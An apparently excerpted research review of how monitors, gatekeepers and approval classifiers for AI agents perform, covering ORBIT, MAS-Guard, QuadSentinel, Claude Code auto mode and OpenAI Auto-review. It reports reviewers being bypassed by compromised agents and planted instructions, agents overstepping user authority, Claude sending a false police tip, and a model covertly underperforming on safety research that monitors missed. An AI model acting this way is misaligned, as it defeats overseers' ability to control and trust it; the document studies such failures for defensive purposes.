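Raising the monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 led to 24 fewer false blocks, but nine more of the 50 attacks succeeded. The lower threshold looks better here because a blocked code change is easy to retry. It would be less suitable where the first attempt matters, as with a reply to someone in distress.

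A compromised agent can also make second attempts, but in these tests its instructions were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the monitor. Hagag and colleagues say this probably makes the defences look stronger than they would be against an attacker who studied them.

### Harmful requests and the effect of an orchestrator

The safety prompt did little against a compromised agent, whose own instructions were harmful, but it did much better when the harmful request came from the user. With no defence, teams of web-browsing agents using Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, carried out 36% of harmful user requests. The safety prompt reduced this to 7%, and the other three defences reduced it to 9% or 10%. A developer who tested only harmful user requests could conclude that a safety prompt works as well as a gatekeeper, which is far from true for compromised agents.

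In the same experiments, adding a supervisor made one system less safe. A single Qwen agent carried out 17% of the harmful requests. When an orchestrator planned the work and handed it to specialists, the figure rose to 36%, an increase of 19 percentage points (interval 7 to 31). One likely reason is that each specialist receives only a small step, such as filling in a form, that looks innocent without the rest of the request. GPT-5.4 carried out 3% of the requests in both arrangements, so the effect may depend on how readily the underlying model refuses.

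### A policy check behind a bypassed Validator

A gatekeeper can also fail because an attacker takes it over. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, studied the consequences in a system with four agents. The Supervisor is ordinary code that passes each task along in a fixed order. The Researcher gathers information, the Validator approves or rejects the task, and the Executor carries it out on a database of email records. The Researcher and the Validator ran on a version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. The team ran a set of 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times with different random seeds.

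In one condition, a compromised routine replaced the Validator and approved everything. With no other checks in place, the Executor carried out every unsafe task. When the researchers added two checks in front of the Executor, it carried out none.

One check requires a signed token, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that is valid for one task and one use. The other is a policy oracle, a program that looks up whether the proposed action is allowed on the resources it names. Much as a reference monitor would, the oracle determines this from the action itself, without relying on the Validator's judgment.

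To keep the failure of the reviewer apart from the damage it causes, Safin and colleagues define a Judgment Bypass Rate:

> Judgment Bypass Rate = unsafe tasks under attack in which the attack bypassed the Validator's review ÷ all unsafe tasks under attack

This rate was 100% with and without the two checks, but the share of unsafe tasks carried out fell from 100% without them to 0% with them. A developer who looked only at the 0% might believe that the Validator was working.

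These figures follow largely from how the researchers set up the test. The bypass rate had to be 100% because the compromised routine never called the model that was supposed to review. Unsafe execution had to be 100% without the checks, because the Executor needed only an approval, and 0% with them, provided the software worked, because the main policy copied the safe and unsafe labels the researchers used for grading. The experiment therefore confirms that the Executor consulted the policy and obeyed it, but not that anyone could write such a policy for a real business.

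A second policy provides somewhat better evidence because the researchers wrote it by hand, without using the labels. It was a short list of permitted actions and resources, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, so again no unsafe task got through. But the same group wrote both the tasks and the policy, and the tasks covered only 13 types of action.

### Why the signature did not help

Safin and colleagues then switched on one check at a time, using a single seed. Every unsafe task went through with only the signature, as if there were no check, and none went through with only the policy oracle.

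The attacker in this test held the signing key, so the compromised Validator could attach a valid signature to any approval. A signature proves who issued an approval, not that the approval was right. Gu and Zhu's proof has a similar gap because it assumes that every approval present when the system starts came from a person.

Signatures may still be useful, since an attacker without the key could not forge an approval, reuse an old one or move it to a different task. The study did not test these cases, so it shows only that a signature cannot replace a check on the action.

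### A Validator that rejected half the safe tasks

In another condition the Validator was working normally, but the Researcher's summary contained a false claim that someone had already approved the task. No unsafe task got through, with or without the extra checks, but the Validator also rejected many safe tasks, 59.3% of them without the checks and 49.1% with them. The checks could not have caused that difference, because they run only after the Validator approves a task. The Validator's rate of false blocks was very uncertain because there were only three seeds, and the interval around 49.1% runs from 28% to 70%.

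These rejections make the 0% rate of unsafe tasks look less impressive, since a Validator that rejected everything would achieve the same rate. The false claim was so conspicuous that the Validator seems to have rejected many tasks because of the claim rather than their content.

To test this, the researchers added an Observer, another call to the same model, which removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the summary. The Observer cannot approve or block tasks. With it in place, the Validator wrongly blocked 8 of the 108 safe tasks (7.4%), down from 53 (49.1%). However, the Validator also began to approve some unsafe tasks, 3 out of 72 (4.2%).

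The policy oracle stopped those three. These few cases are more informative than the fall from 100% to 0%, because a working reviewer misjudged them and a coded check caught the errors. Safin and colleagues expect the Observer to do worse against subtler false claims, but the oracle's answer would not change, because it never reads the summary.

### Checks before every tool call in GuardianAgentBench

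Agents also fail when no one is attacking them. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 scenarios in which a single agent does office work, such as answering customers or managing calendars. In 182 of them, the tools return problematic results, such as errors, incomplete data or text meant to redirect the agent. The best of six models passed 74.8% of the scenarios on average.

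The researchers then added three guardrails. Before each tool call, the program checks whether the call has valid arguments, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needed, and whether the call is redundant. If a check fails, the agent receives feedback and can revise its plan twice. If the second revision also fails, the program blocks the call and alerts a person.

Code ensures that these guardrails run and that the agent cannot ignore the result, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes each judgement. The paper describes the guardrails as rule-based, which is true only of the code that runs them. The results are therefore evidence for mandatory model review, not for verdicts written in code.

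The guardrails raised scores more than a safety prompt did for all six models. The prompt changed scores by −0.3 to +5.5 points, and the guardrails raised them by 2.8 to 7.7. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.4 points from the prompt and 5.7 from the guardrails.

For this model on one framework, LlamaIndex, the researchers also compared individual scenarios. With the guardrails, the agent passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them (19.9%) and failed two of the 429 it had passed (0.5%), which raised its overall pass rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. An agent's results vary from run to run, but simply repeating the test should turn about as many passes into failures as failures into passes, so a split of 30 to two is far too uneven to be chance.

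The 0.5% is not directly comparable with the monitor's 28% in ORBIT because the two papers count different events. Naik and colleagues count a false positive only when a scenario that had passed ends in failure. Hagag and colleagues count any run with at least one wrong block, even if the agent recovered and finished the job. ORBIT's monitor might also have scored close to zero by Naik and colleagues' measure.

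Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the study's scenarios and expected sequences of tool calls, and graded the agents. A guardrail running on the same model may steer an agent towards the sequence that the grader scores higher, even when another would also work. Human reviewers limited this risk by discarding scenarios with several valid solutions, and they agreed with the model's grades in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Running the guardrails on a different company's model would be a better safeguard.

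All but one of the researchers work at Vectara, which sells an agent platform and has a commercial interest in showing that agents need guarding. Vectara's platform was one of the three frameworks in the benchmark, but the guardrail tests ran on LlamaIndex.

Nearly half of Claude Opus 4.5's failures on LlamaIndex came from skipping a tool it needed. A reminder fixes this kind of mistake when the agent is trying to do the task, and the critic that Zhang and colleagues gave their coding agents fixed it too. The benchmark does not show how the guardrails would handle an agent working against them. Even with a cooperative agent, 121 of the 151 failures remained.

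### QuadSentinel's rules and its referee

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QUADSENTINEL*, tried to move more of the decision from a model's judgement into logic. Before the system runs, a model translates a written policy into a list of facts that can be true or false and a set of rules about them. A ban on publishing secrets becomes:

> not (sensitive_info and publish_content)

Four components then examine every action and every message between agents. A state tracker decides which facts are now true. A policy verifier tests the rules against those facts. A threat watcher keeps a running score for each agent:

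> new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × risk of the latest step

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the past loses its influence on the score. A higher score makes the guard check more facts and apply stricter thresholds. Finally, a referee allows or denies the step and gives a reason, which the agent can use to correct itself.

The coded part runs between two language-model calls, one that decides whether the text is sensitive and one that produces the final ruling, and either call can be wrong.

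On ST-WebAgentBench, a set of web-based office tasks with written safety rules, QuadSentinel made the right decision in 93.6% of cases and wrongly blocked 3.4% of safe ones. ShieldAgent, an earlier guard that reviews only tool calls, was right in 91.1% of cases and wrongly blocked 4.4% of safe ones. Putting the policy in the agent's prompt was much worse, with 77.9% of decisions right and 24.2% of safe cases blocked.

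The other benchmark, AgentHarm, pairs harmful tasks with harmless versions. The comparison with ShieldAgent is less fair there, because ShieldAgent guarded a plain language model and QuadSentinel guarded a team of agents. Yang and colleagues also counted a refusal by the underlying model as a block, which gives the guard credit for some of the model's own caution. Their ablation is more informative because it keeps the team the same:

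| Version | Harmful tasks blocked | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.2% | 2.3% |
| Single referee | 100% | 34.1% |
| No threat watcher | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| Every fact checked at every step | 85.2% | 7.4% |

In the full system, a small model rules first and a stronger model reviews only the denials, so the second model can cancel blocks but not add them. It removed most of the false blocks, but also some correct ones. Unlike gatekeepers in series, this extra reviewer makes the system more lenient because it can overrule the first.

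Which version is better depends on the cost of each error. The percentages fit 88 harmful and 88 harmless tasks, so the full system missed 13 harmful tasks and wrongly blocked two harmless ones. The single referee missed none and wrongly blocked 30. If a miss costs *m* times as much as a false block, the two versions are equally good when:

> 13m + 2 = 30, so m ≈ 2.2

That calculation assumes that half of all tasks are harmful. If only 2% are, there are 49 harmless tasks for every harmful one, and the break-even value rises to about 106. A developer guarding a bank's payment system might accept that trade-off, but one guarding an email-drafting tool probably would not.

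Checking every fact at every step tripled the number of false blocks and did not catch any additional harmful tasks. The extra checks gave the model more chances to misjudge a fact and badly drafted rules more chances to apply. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guard depends on a good translation of the policy, and that an attacker could mislead the model that judges the facts.

### What code can and cannot check

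Few studies switch coded checks and model-based checks on and off separately. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) does so for a guard system developed at Oracle. The system's coded checks cover which agents may contact each other, which message formats they may use and which capabilities each agent may have. One set of model-based checks looks inside each agent for planted instructions and for actions the user did not request. Another set compares the content of messages between agents with a written description of each agent's role.

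These are the shares of attacks that succeeded across six benchmarks, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the model behind the agents. The margins of error are about one point or less:

| Checks switched on | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Coded checks only | 26.4% |
| Message-content checks only | 21.7% |
| Checks inside agents only | 7.8% |
| Checks inside agents and coded checks | 7.7% |
| Both kinds of model-based check | 5.1% |
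| All three | 4.8% |

The coded checks made almost no difference, alone or in combination. Safin and colleagues' coded policy stopped everything because, in their email system, the name of an action and the resources it touched were enough to tell whether it was unsafe. Many of the attacks on MAS-Guard, however, came in correctly formatted messages from agents that were allowed to send them. In one example, a request about a quiz for one student grew into a request for the records of every student. The route and the format were both valid, so only the check that read the content blocked it.

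Code could also have stopped that request if the developer had limited the database tool to one student's records per task. A coded check can test anything the program stores as a definite value, such as a recipient, an amount, a file, a count or the order of two steps. It is very hard to get past such a check by persuasion, because a persuasive message does not change the values in a lookup table. A person or a model still has to judge whether a paragraph is cruel or a summary is misleading.

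Code can also control where information goes without judging what it means. FIDES, one of the systems that Kachuee and colleagues used for comparison, keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. It cut the rate of successful attacks from 24.0% to 1.2% on a benchmark where malicious instructions spread between agents, and from 23.1% to zero on one about leaks of private data. On a third benchmark, which includes attacks that arrive by other paths, the rate fell only from 44.6% to 39.3%. FIDES also lowered success on ordinary tasks from 50.0% to 43.3%, because agents sometimes need the data it withholds. With MAS-Guard, success on those tasks was 48.4%.

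MAS-Guard can inspect messages from an outside company's agent, but not the tools that the agent uses internally. If its checks exceed a time limit set by the developer, it lets whatever it is checking proceed. Kachuee and colleagues also warn that a policy can be too loose to restrict harmful actions or so strict that it stops legitimate work.

Coded checks could in principle catch collusion. In the hospital example, a program could keep a single list of every agent's orders for a patient and compare each new order with a table of dangerous combinations. It would stop drug B, however harmless the order looked, as long as the table included that pair. ORBIT's security flaws are harder to catch this way, because nobody can list in advance every pair of code changes that is dangerous together.

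## Failures of oversight roles in recorded runs and deployed systems

In the tests above, researchers chose the faults that each reviewer would face. Records of ordinary runs show how reviewers responded to faults that nobody planned. Most of this evidence comes from researchers who labelled recorded runs of multi-agent systems and from companies that let a model approve or block their coding agents' actions.

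### How researchers labelled 1,642 runs

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. A trace is the full record of a run, including the messages between agents. Six experts first read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and noted every kind of failure until further reading turned up nothing new. They identified 14 failure modes.

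Three experts then labelled traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round of disagreements. Their agreement eventually reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. It found 77% of the failures that the experts had labelled, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs.

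Verification problems made up 23.5% of all the failures found: incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) and runs that ended too early (6.2%). Agents that left their assigned roles accounted for another 1.5%. The percentages for the 14 failure modes add up to 100, so they are shares of failures, and one run could contain several. They do not measure how likely a reviewer is to fail in a given run. The rates are also dated, because most of the systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

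Counts for two older open-weight models come closer to that. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both simulate a software company, 100 times with each model. The table gives the number of runs with each failure:

| Failure | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete check | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
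| Incorrect check | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |
| Agent left its role | 4 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| Agent ignored another's input | 2 | 12 | 42 | 40 |

ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing, which probably explains its lead over MetaGPT with Qwen. With CodeLlama, a much weaker model, the lead disappears, and ChatDev's agents leave their roles in 45 runs, compared with four with Qwen. A review phase helps little if the model running it cannot review or stay in its role. The same systems may therefore fail in these ways far less often with newer models.

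Many of the verifiers made only superficial checks, even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program that compiled but was unusable, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

Poor checking also occurred in successful runs. In ChatDev, o1 flagged incomplete checks in 10% of both successful and failed runs, and incorrect checks in 20% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 runs, but the pattern is plausible because a careless reviewer does no damage when the work it approves is good. A high success rate can therefore hide a reviewer that would miss a serious fault.

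### What changed with a stronger verifier

Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev. In one, they rewrote the prompts so that only a senior agent could end a discussion, and told the verifier to look for problems specific to the task. In the other, the agents kept working until the one playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or until they reached a maximum number of rounds. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the first change and to 40.6% with the second.

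Those percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 tasks. Even if the loop gained five tasks and lost none, a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 16. The cause is also unclear. In the main text, the researchers credit the 15.6-point gain to a new check of the program against the overall objective, but in the appendix they describe the loop. A developer would draw different lessons depending on whether the gain came from a better criterion or a more binding verdict.

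A second trial used AG2, a framework that grew out of AutoGen, on 200 maths problems with six repetitions:

| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Longer prompt with a verification section | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Separate Verifier that alone can end the discussion | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4, the separate Verifier made no clear difference (p = 0.4), even though it was a gatekeeper, whereas the longer prompt asked the existing agents to check their answer. With GPT-4o, both versions did better than the original. Neither version tests verification alone, because the longer prompt also told the agents what to do when a problem lacked necessary information, and the version with the Verifier also split the solving between two new agents.

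### Trace studies from 2026

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies the same labels to two newer open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists failure rates for its own runs, but they match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal, so they cannot count as a second measurement.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which review broke down among agents estimating probabilities for prediction markets. In one, a pipeline gave a confident estimate even though its fixed order gave later agents no opportunity to check whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In the other, agents criticised each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

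*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private. It lists a failure called "detection without consequence", in which a check finds a fault but nothing changes. The closest label in Cemri and colleagues' older list is incorrect verification, so the 9.1% they found may include reviewers that were right but had no effect. Making those reviewers more accurate would not help.

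### The approval classifier in Claude Code

Coding agents often ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a model decides instead of the user.

Ordinary code first sorts the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and other potentially more damaging actions go to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and refers the matter to the user, which also limits how often the agent can retry.

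The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve something, and removed tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Leaving both in made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But removing them also takes away useful context, so when an agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

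Review takes place in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Anything it flags goes to a second stage, where the model reasons before it decides. Anthropic published error rates at launch for the first stage alone and for both together:

| Version | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
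|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one the agent takes to help the user but that goes beyond what the user authorised. As in QuadSentinel, the second stage can cancel a block but not add one, so it accepts more missed dangers in exchange for fewer interruptions. OpenAI made a similar choice for the agent that reviews every proposed code change inside the company. OpenAI accepted that the agent would catch a modestly smaller share of faults, because people bypass a defence that is slow or noisy.

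The 17% miss rate is the figure closest to real use, but it is based on only nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

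Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be mistakes if overeager actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten overeager ones and block about 40 harmless ones, so about five blocks in six would be mistakes. A mistaken block usually only forces a retry. The rate is also measured per action rather than per run, so it is not comparable with the 28% for ORBIT's monitor.

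Auto mode also reviews work passed between agents. When the main agent assigns a task to a subagent, the classifier can refuse the assignment. This check matters because the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message inside the subagent, so every task there appears authorised. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reads the subagent's full action history. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results rather than blocking them.

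One outside stress test produced much worse results, according to a summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test varied how many things an action would affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among actions in the tier it reviews. Because the cases were constructed and the summary is second-hand, the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they suggest that the 17% depends heavily on which cases a tester picks.

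### Comparing the classifier with people

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding task. The testers refused in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

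A person refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study. Developers might be more careful with their own files, so the 13.6% may be too low for them.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in each real session that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

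The gap could reflect which sessions the systems flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and six in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the shares of flagged sessions that caused serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally harmful. Users also chose the mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

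The announcement also reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, whose engineers use auto mode, included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false blocks alone could produce that figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

Specific incidents are better evidence that the classifier can prevent harm. Someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control. The classifier correctly identified the fault and blocked the action before it took effect. Anthropic selected this case, so it isn't evidence of how often the classifier succeeds.

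The announcement also covers a test in which Apollo Research, a safety company, put synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the test attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

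### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox that limits which files and networks they can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent, run on GPT-5.4, that decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox.

In an example of 10,000 Codex actions that illustrates the reviewer's use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. It approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer therefore denied about 1% of the actions it reviewed.

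OpenAI did not publish a direct false-block rate. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that Trębacz and colleagues compared with requests users had approved. The remaining 0.9% would be false blocks only if those users were right, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands they do not fully understand.

On synthetic data, the reviewer failed to stop 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of attacks that used planted instructions to run code remotely, steal secrets or upload data. The attack miss rate rose to 9.8% when the researchers included other attacks, such as destructive deletions, but they considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. The 9.7% for overeager actions and Anthropic's 17% do not show which reviewer is more accurate, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions.

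Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer and that the reviewer does not guarantee security. They also say it does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could do harm inside the sandbox or make a request that looks innocent.

### Runs with and without a reviewer

None of these figures from ordinary use shows what would have happened without the reviewer. A blocked command might have failed anyway, or the agent might have corrected itself. Turning off review during real work to find out could cause the harm the reviewer is there to prevent.

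Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested coding agents in July 2026 on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each scenario ten times. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. This reduction of about two-thirds can't be attributed entirely to the reviewer, because Auto-review mode also keeps the sandbox. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published these results.

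None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode. Without auto mode's safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the zero success rate with auto mode is weak evidence that the reviewer prevents attacks.

### Failures that people found late

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole runs.

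In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including sending Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police department says Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without telling its users. In a coding test, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when the same kind of work was framed differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which researchers had first noticed the problem.

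The second case is especially hard for a gatekeeper because an agent that quietly leaves work undone may never propose an action that a reviewer should block. Halting the agent, as in Schneider's example of the seller, would not get the work done.

After the October report, Anthropic tested automatic blocking tools on the cases it had found, and the tools stopped all of them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Stopping known cases is a reasonable minimum, but it does not show how the tools would handle a new kind of failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another live check, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

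### Estimating harm that nobody noticed

Counts of failures in deployed systems include only the failures that someone has found. In July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations and found incidents going back to April. The delay shows that a harmful action can go unnoticed in a log for three months. It isn't evidence of how well a live reviewer performs, because those evaluations ran without the monitoring that Anthropic uses for public models.

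The same problem affects Anthropic's 52 overeager actions. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes any action that everyone overlooked. If the actions that people overlook are also harder for a model to recognise, the classifier's true miss rate is above 17%.

Code can search a log for skipped reviews, but finding harmful actions that a reviewer approved usually takes human judgement. A developer could have people check a random sample of the actions that went ahead, including those that never needed approval. The sample would have to be large. If people check 1,000 actions and find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 30 in 10,000. OpenAI's reviewer denied seven in 10,000, so that result would not rule out that more harmful actions got through than the reviewer stopped. Even if all seven denials were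 correct, ruling that out would take checking about 4,300 actions and finding no harm.

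## How agent pipelines are evaluated and how supervisor studies compare

A developer can roughly estimate how much harm got past a reviewer by checking a sample of the actions it approved. This check doesn't show how much harm would have got through without a reviewer, or whether whoever checks the sample misses the same things as the reviewer. Finding out either depends on how the developer designs the evaluation.

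### Designing a trial of a supervisor

A trial needs a specific failure that the supervisor should prevent, such as a code change that adds a security flaw or a reply that recommends a dose. "Unsafe output" is too vague, since two graders may disagree about what it covers. The test cases must contain that failure, and if the content agents rarely produce it, the developer has to plant it.

The developer then runs the same cases with and without the supervisor and changes nothing else. Comparing two separately built systems is much less informative, because the difference may come from the framework rather than the supervisor. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested the same multi-agent designs in three frameworks, with three mid-priced models, on six sets of tasks. The best and worst models differed by 14.2 percentage points on average, and the best and worst frameworks by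 12.4. On travel tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 in one framework and 59.5 in another. Some of this is chance, but the gaps are larger than the 2.8 to 7.7 points that guardrails added in Guardian Agent Bench.

A reviewer that demands revisions also gives the content agent another attempt, which might help by itself. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) controlled for this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark gives a coding agent a chain of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last, and grades the code with tests that the agent never sees. When the program told agents only that verification had failed and let them attempt one repair, the share of chains they completed rose from 51% to 59%. A fresh start on the same code without that message did not help, so the gain came from the message. With repairs, the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had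 worked also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

In a second control, Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random to measure the effect of false blocks. About 98% of the needless repairs left the code working. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half cancelled most of the check's benefit. A developer could run the same two controls on any supervisor that sends work back. The results might be worse in a health conversation, where the content agent has no tests to run before it replaces a good reply.

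Every trial should include harmless tasks, as in ORBIT, to show whether the supervisor blocks acceptable work too. Hagag and colleagues also score each agent 0 if it refused to take part in an attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps without carrying them out, and 1 if it carried them out. This helps distinguish harm that a defence stopped from harm that the agents never attempted.

Youden's J combines the two kinds of error in a reviewer's verdicts:

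> J = share of bad outputs rejected − share of good outputs rejected

A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer that approves everything scores 0, and so does one that rejects outputs at random, however often it intervenes.

Cuadron and Gupta used this measure on ten current models, each of which reviewed 1,090 wrong pieces of code and 1,090 correct ones. Each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No reviewer's J exceeded 0.15, and on average the models were right 53% of the time. Intervention rates would have made the strict reviewers look far more effective than the lenient ones. The wrong code contained mistakes that coding agents had already missed, so it was probably harder to judge than code with planted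 faults. However, a reviewer at the end of a pipeline would face the same kind of code.

### Checking the outcome

Researchers should check the outcome in the environment when possible. When the outcome is text, they often use an LLM judge instead. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) surveys the main designs. A single model may score one output, choose between two, or work through a checklist. Several models may debate a score, or an agent with tools may inspect the whole run.

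Access to evidence can make an AI judge agree with human graders much more often. Yu describes a comparison on 55 software tasks in which an agent judge that examined the intermediate steps disagreed with the majority of human graders 0.3% of the time, while a model that saw only the final output disagreed 31% of the time. The agent judge could open files and check whether code compiled, but it would have no equivalent check for whether a reply was kind.

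Researchers should test a judge before relying on its scores. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, compares the verdicts of a panel of judges with human labels and reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.55, which is useful but leaves many disagreements. As with routing accuracy, percentage agreement can be misleading when unsafe replies are rare, because a judge that labels every reply safe would still agree with most human labels. Researchers should therefore also report how many of the unsafe replies the judge found.

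*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that some judges were too lenient, accepting partial evidence as if it satisfied a whole requirement, while others were too strict, adding requirements that the rubric did not contain. In a study of supervisors, a lenient judge would overlook failures that the supervisor let through, and a strict one would report failures that were not there.

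### When a model judges its own work

If a developer uses one model as the content agent, the supervisor and the judge, one risk is that the model prefers its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested eight models on pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Several of the other models showed little bias, and some undervalued their own answers.

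Wataoka and colleagues suggest that model judges favour familiar text. Most of the models they could test rated text higher than people did when it was easy for the model to predict, whether or not the model had written it. They could not run this test on GPT-4, and all eight models in the study are now old.

Favouritism may not fully explain a gap like GPT-4's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that judges also make mistakes on difficult questions when another model wrote the worse answer. Favouritism should be measured by how much more often a judge prefers its own bad answer than a similarly bad answer from a comparable model.

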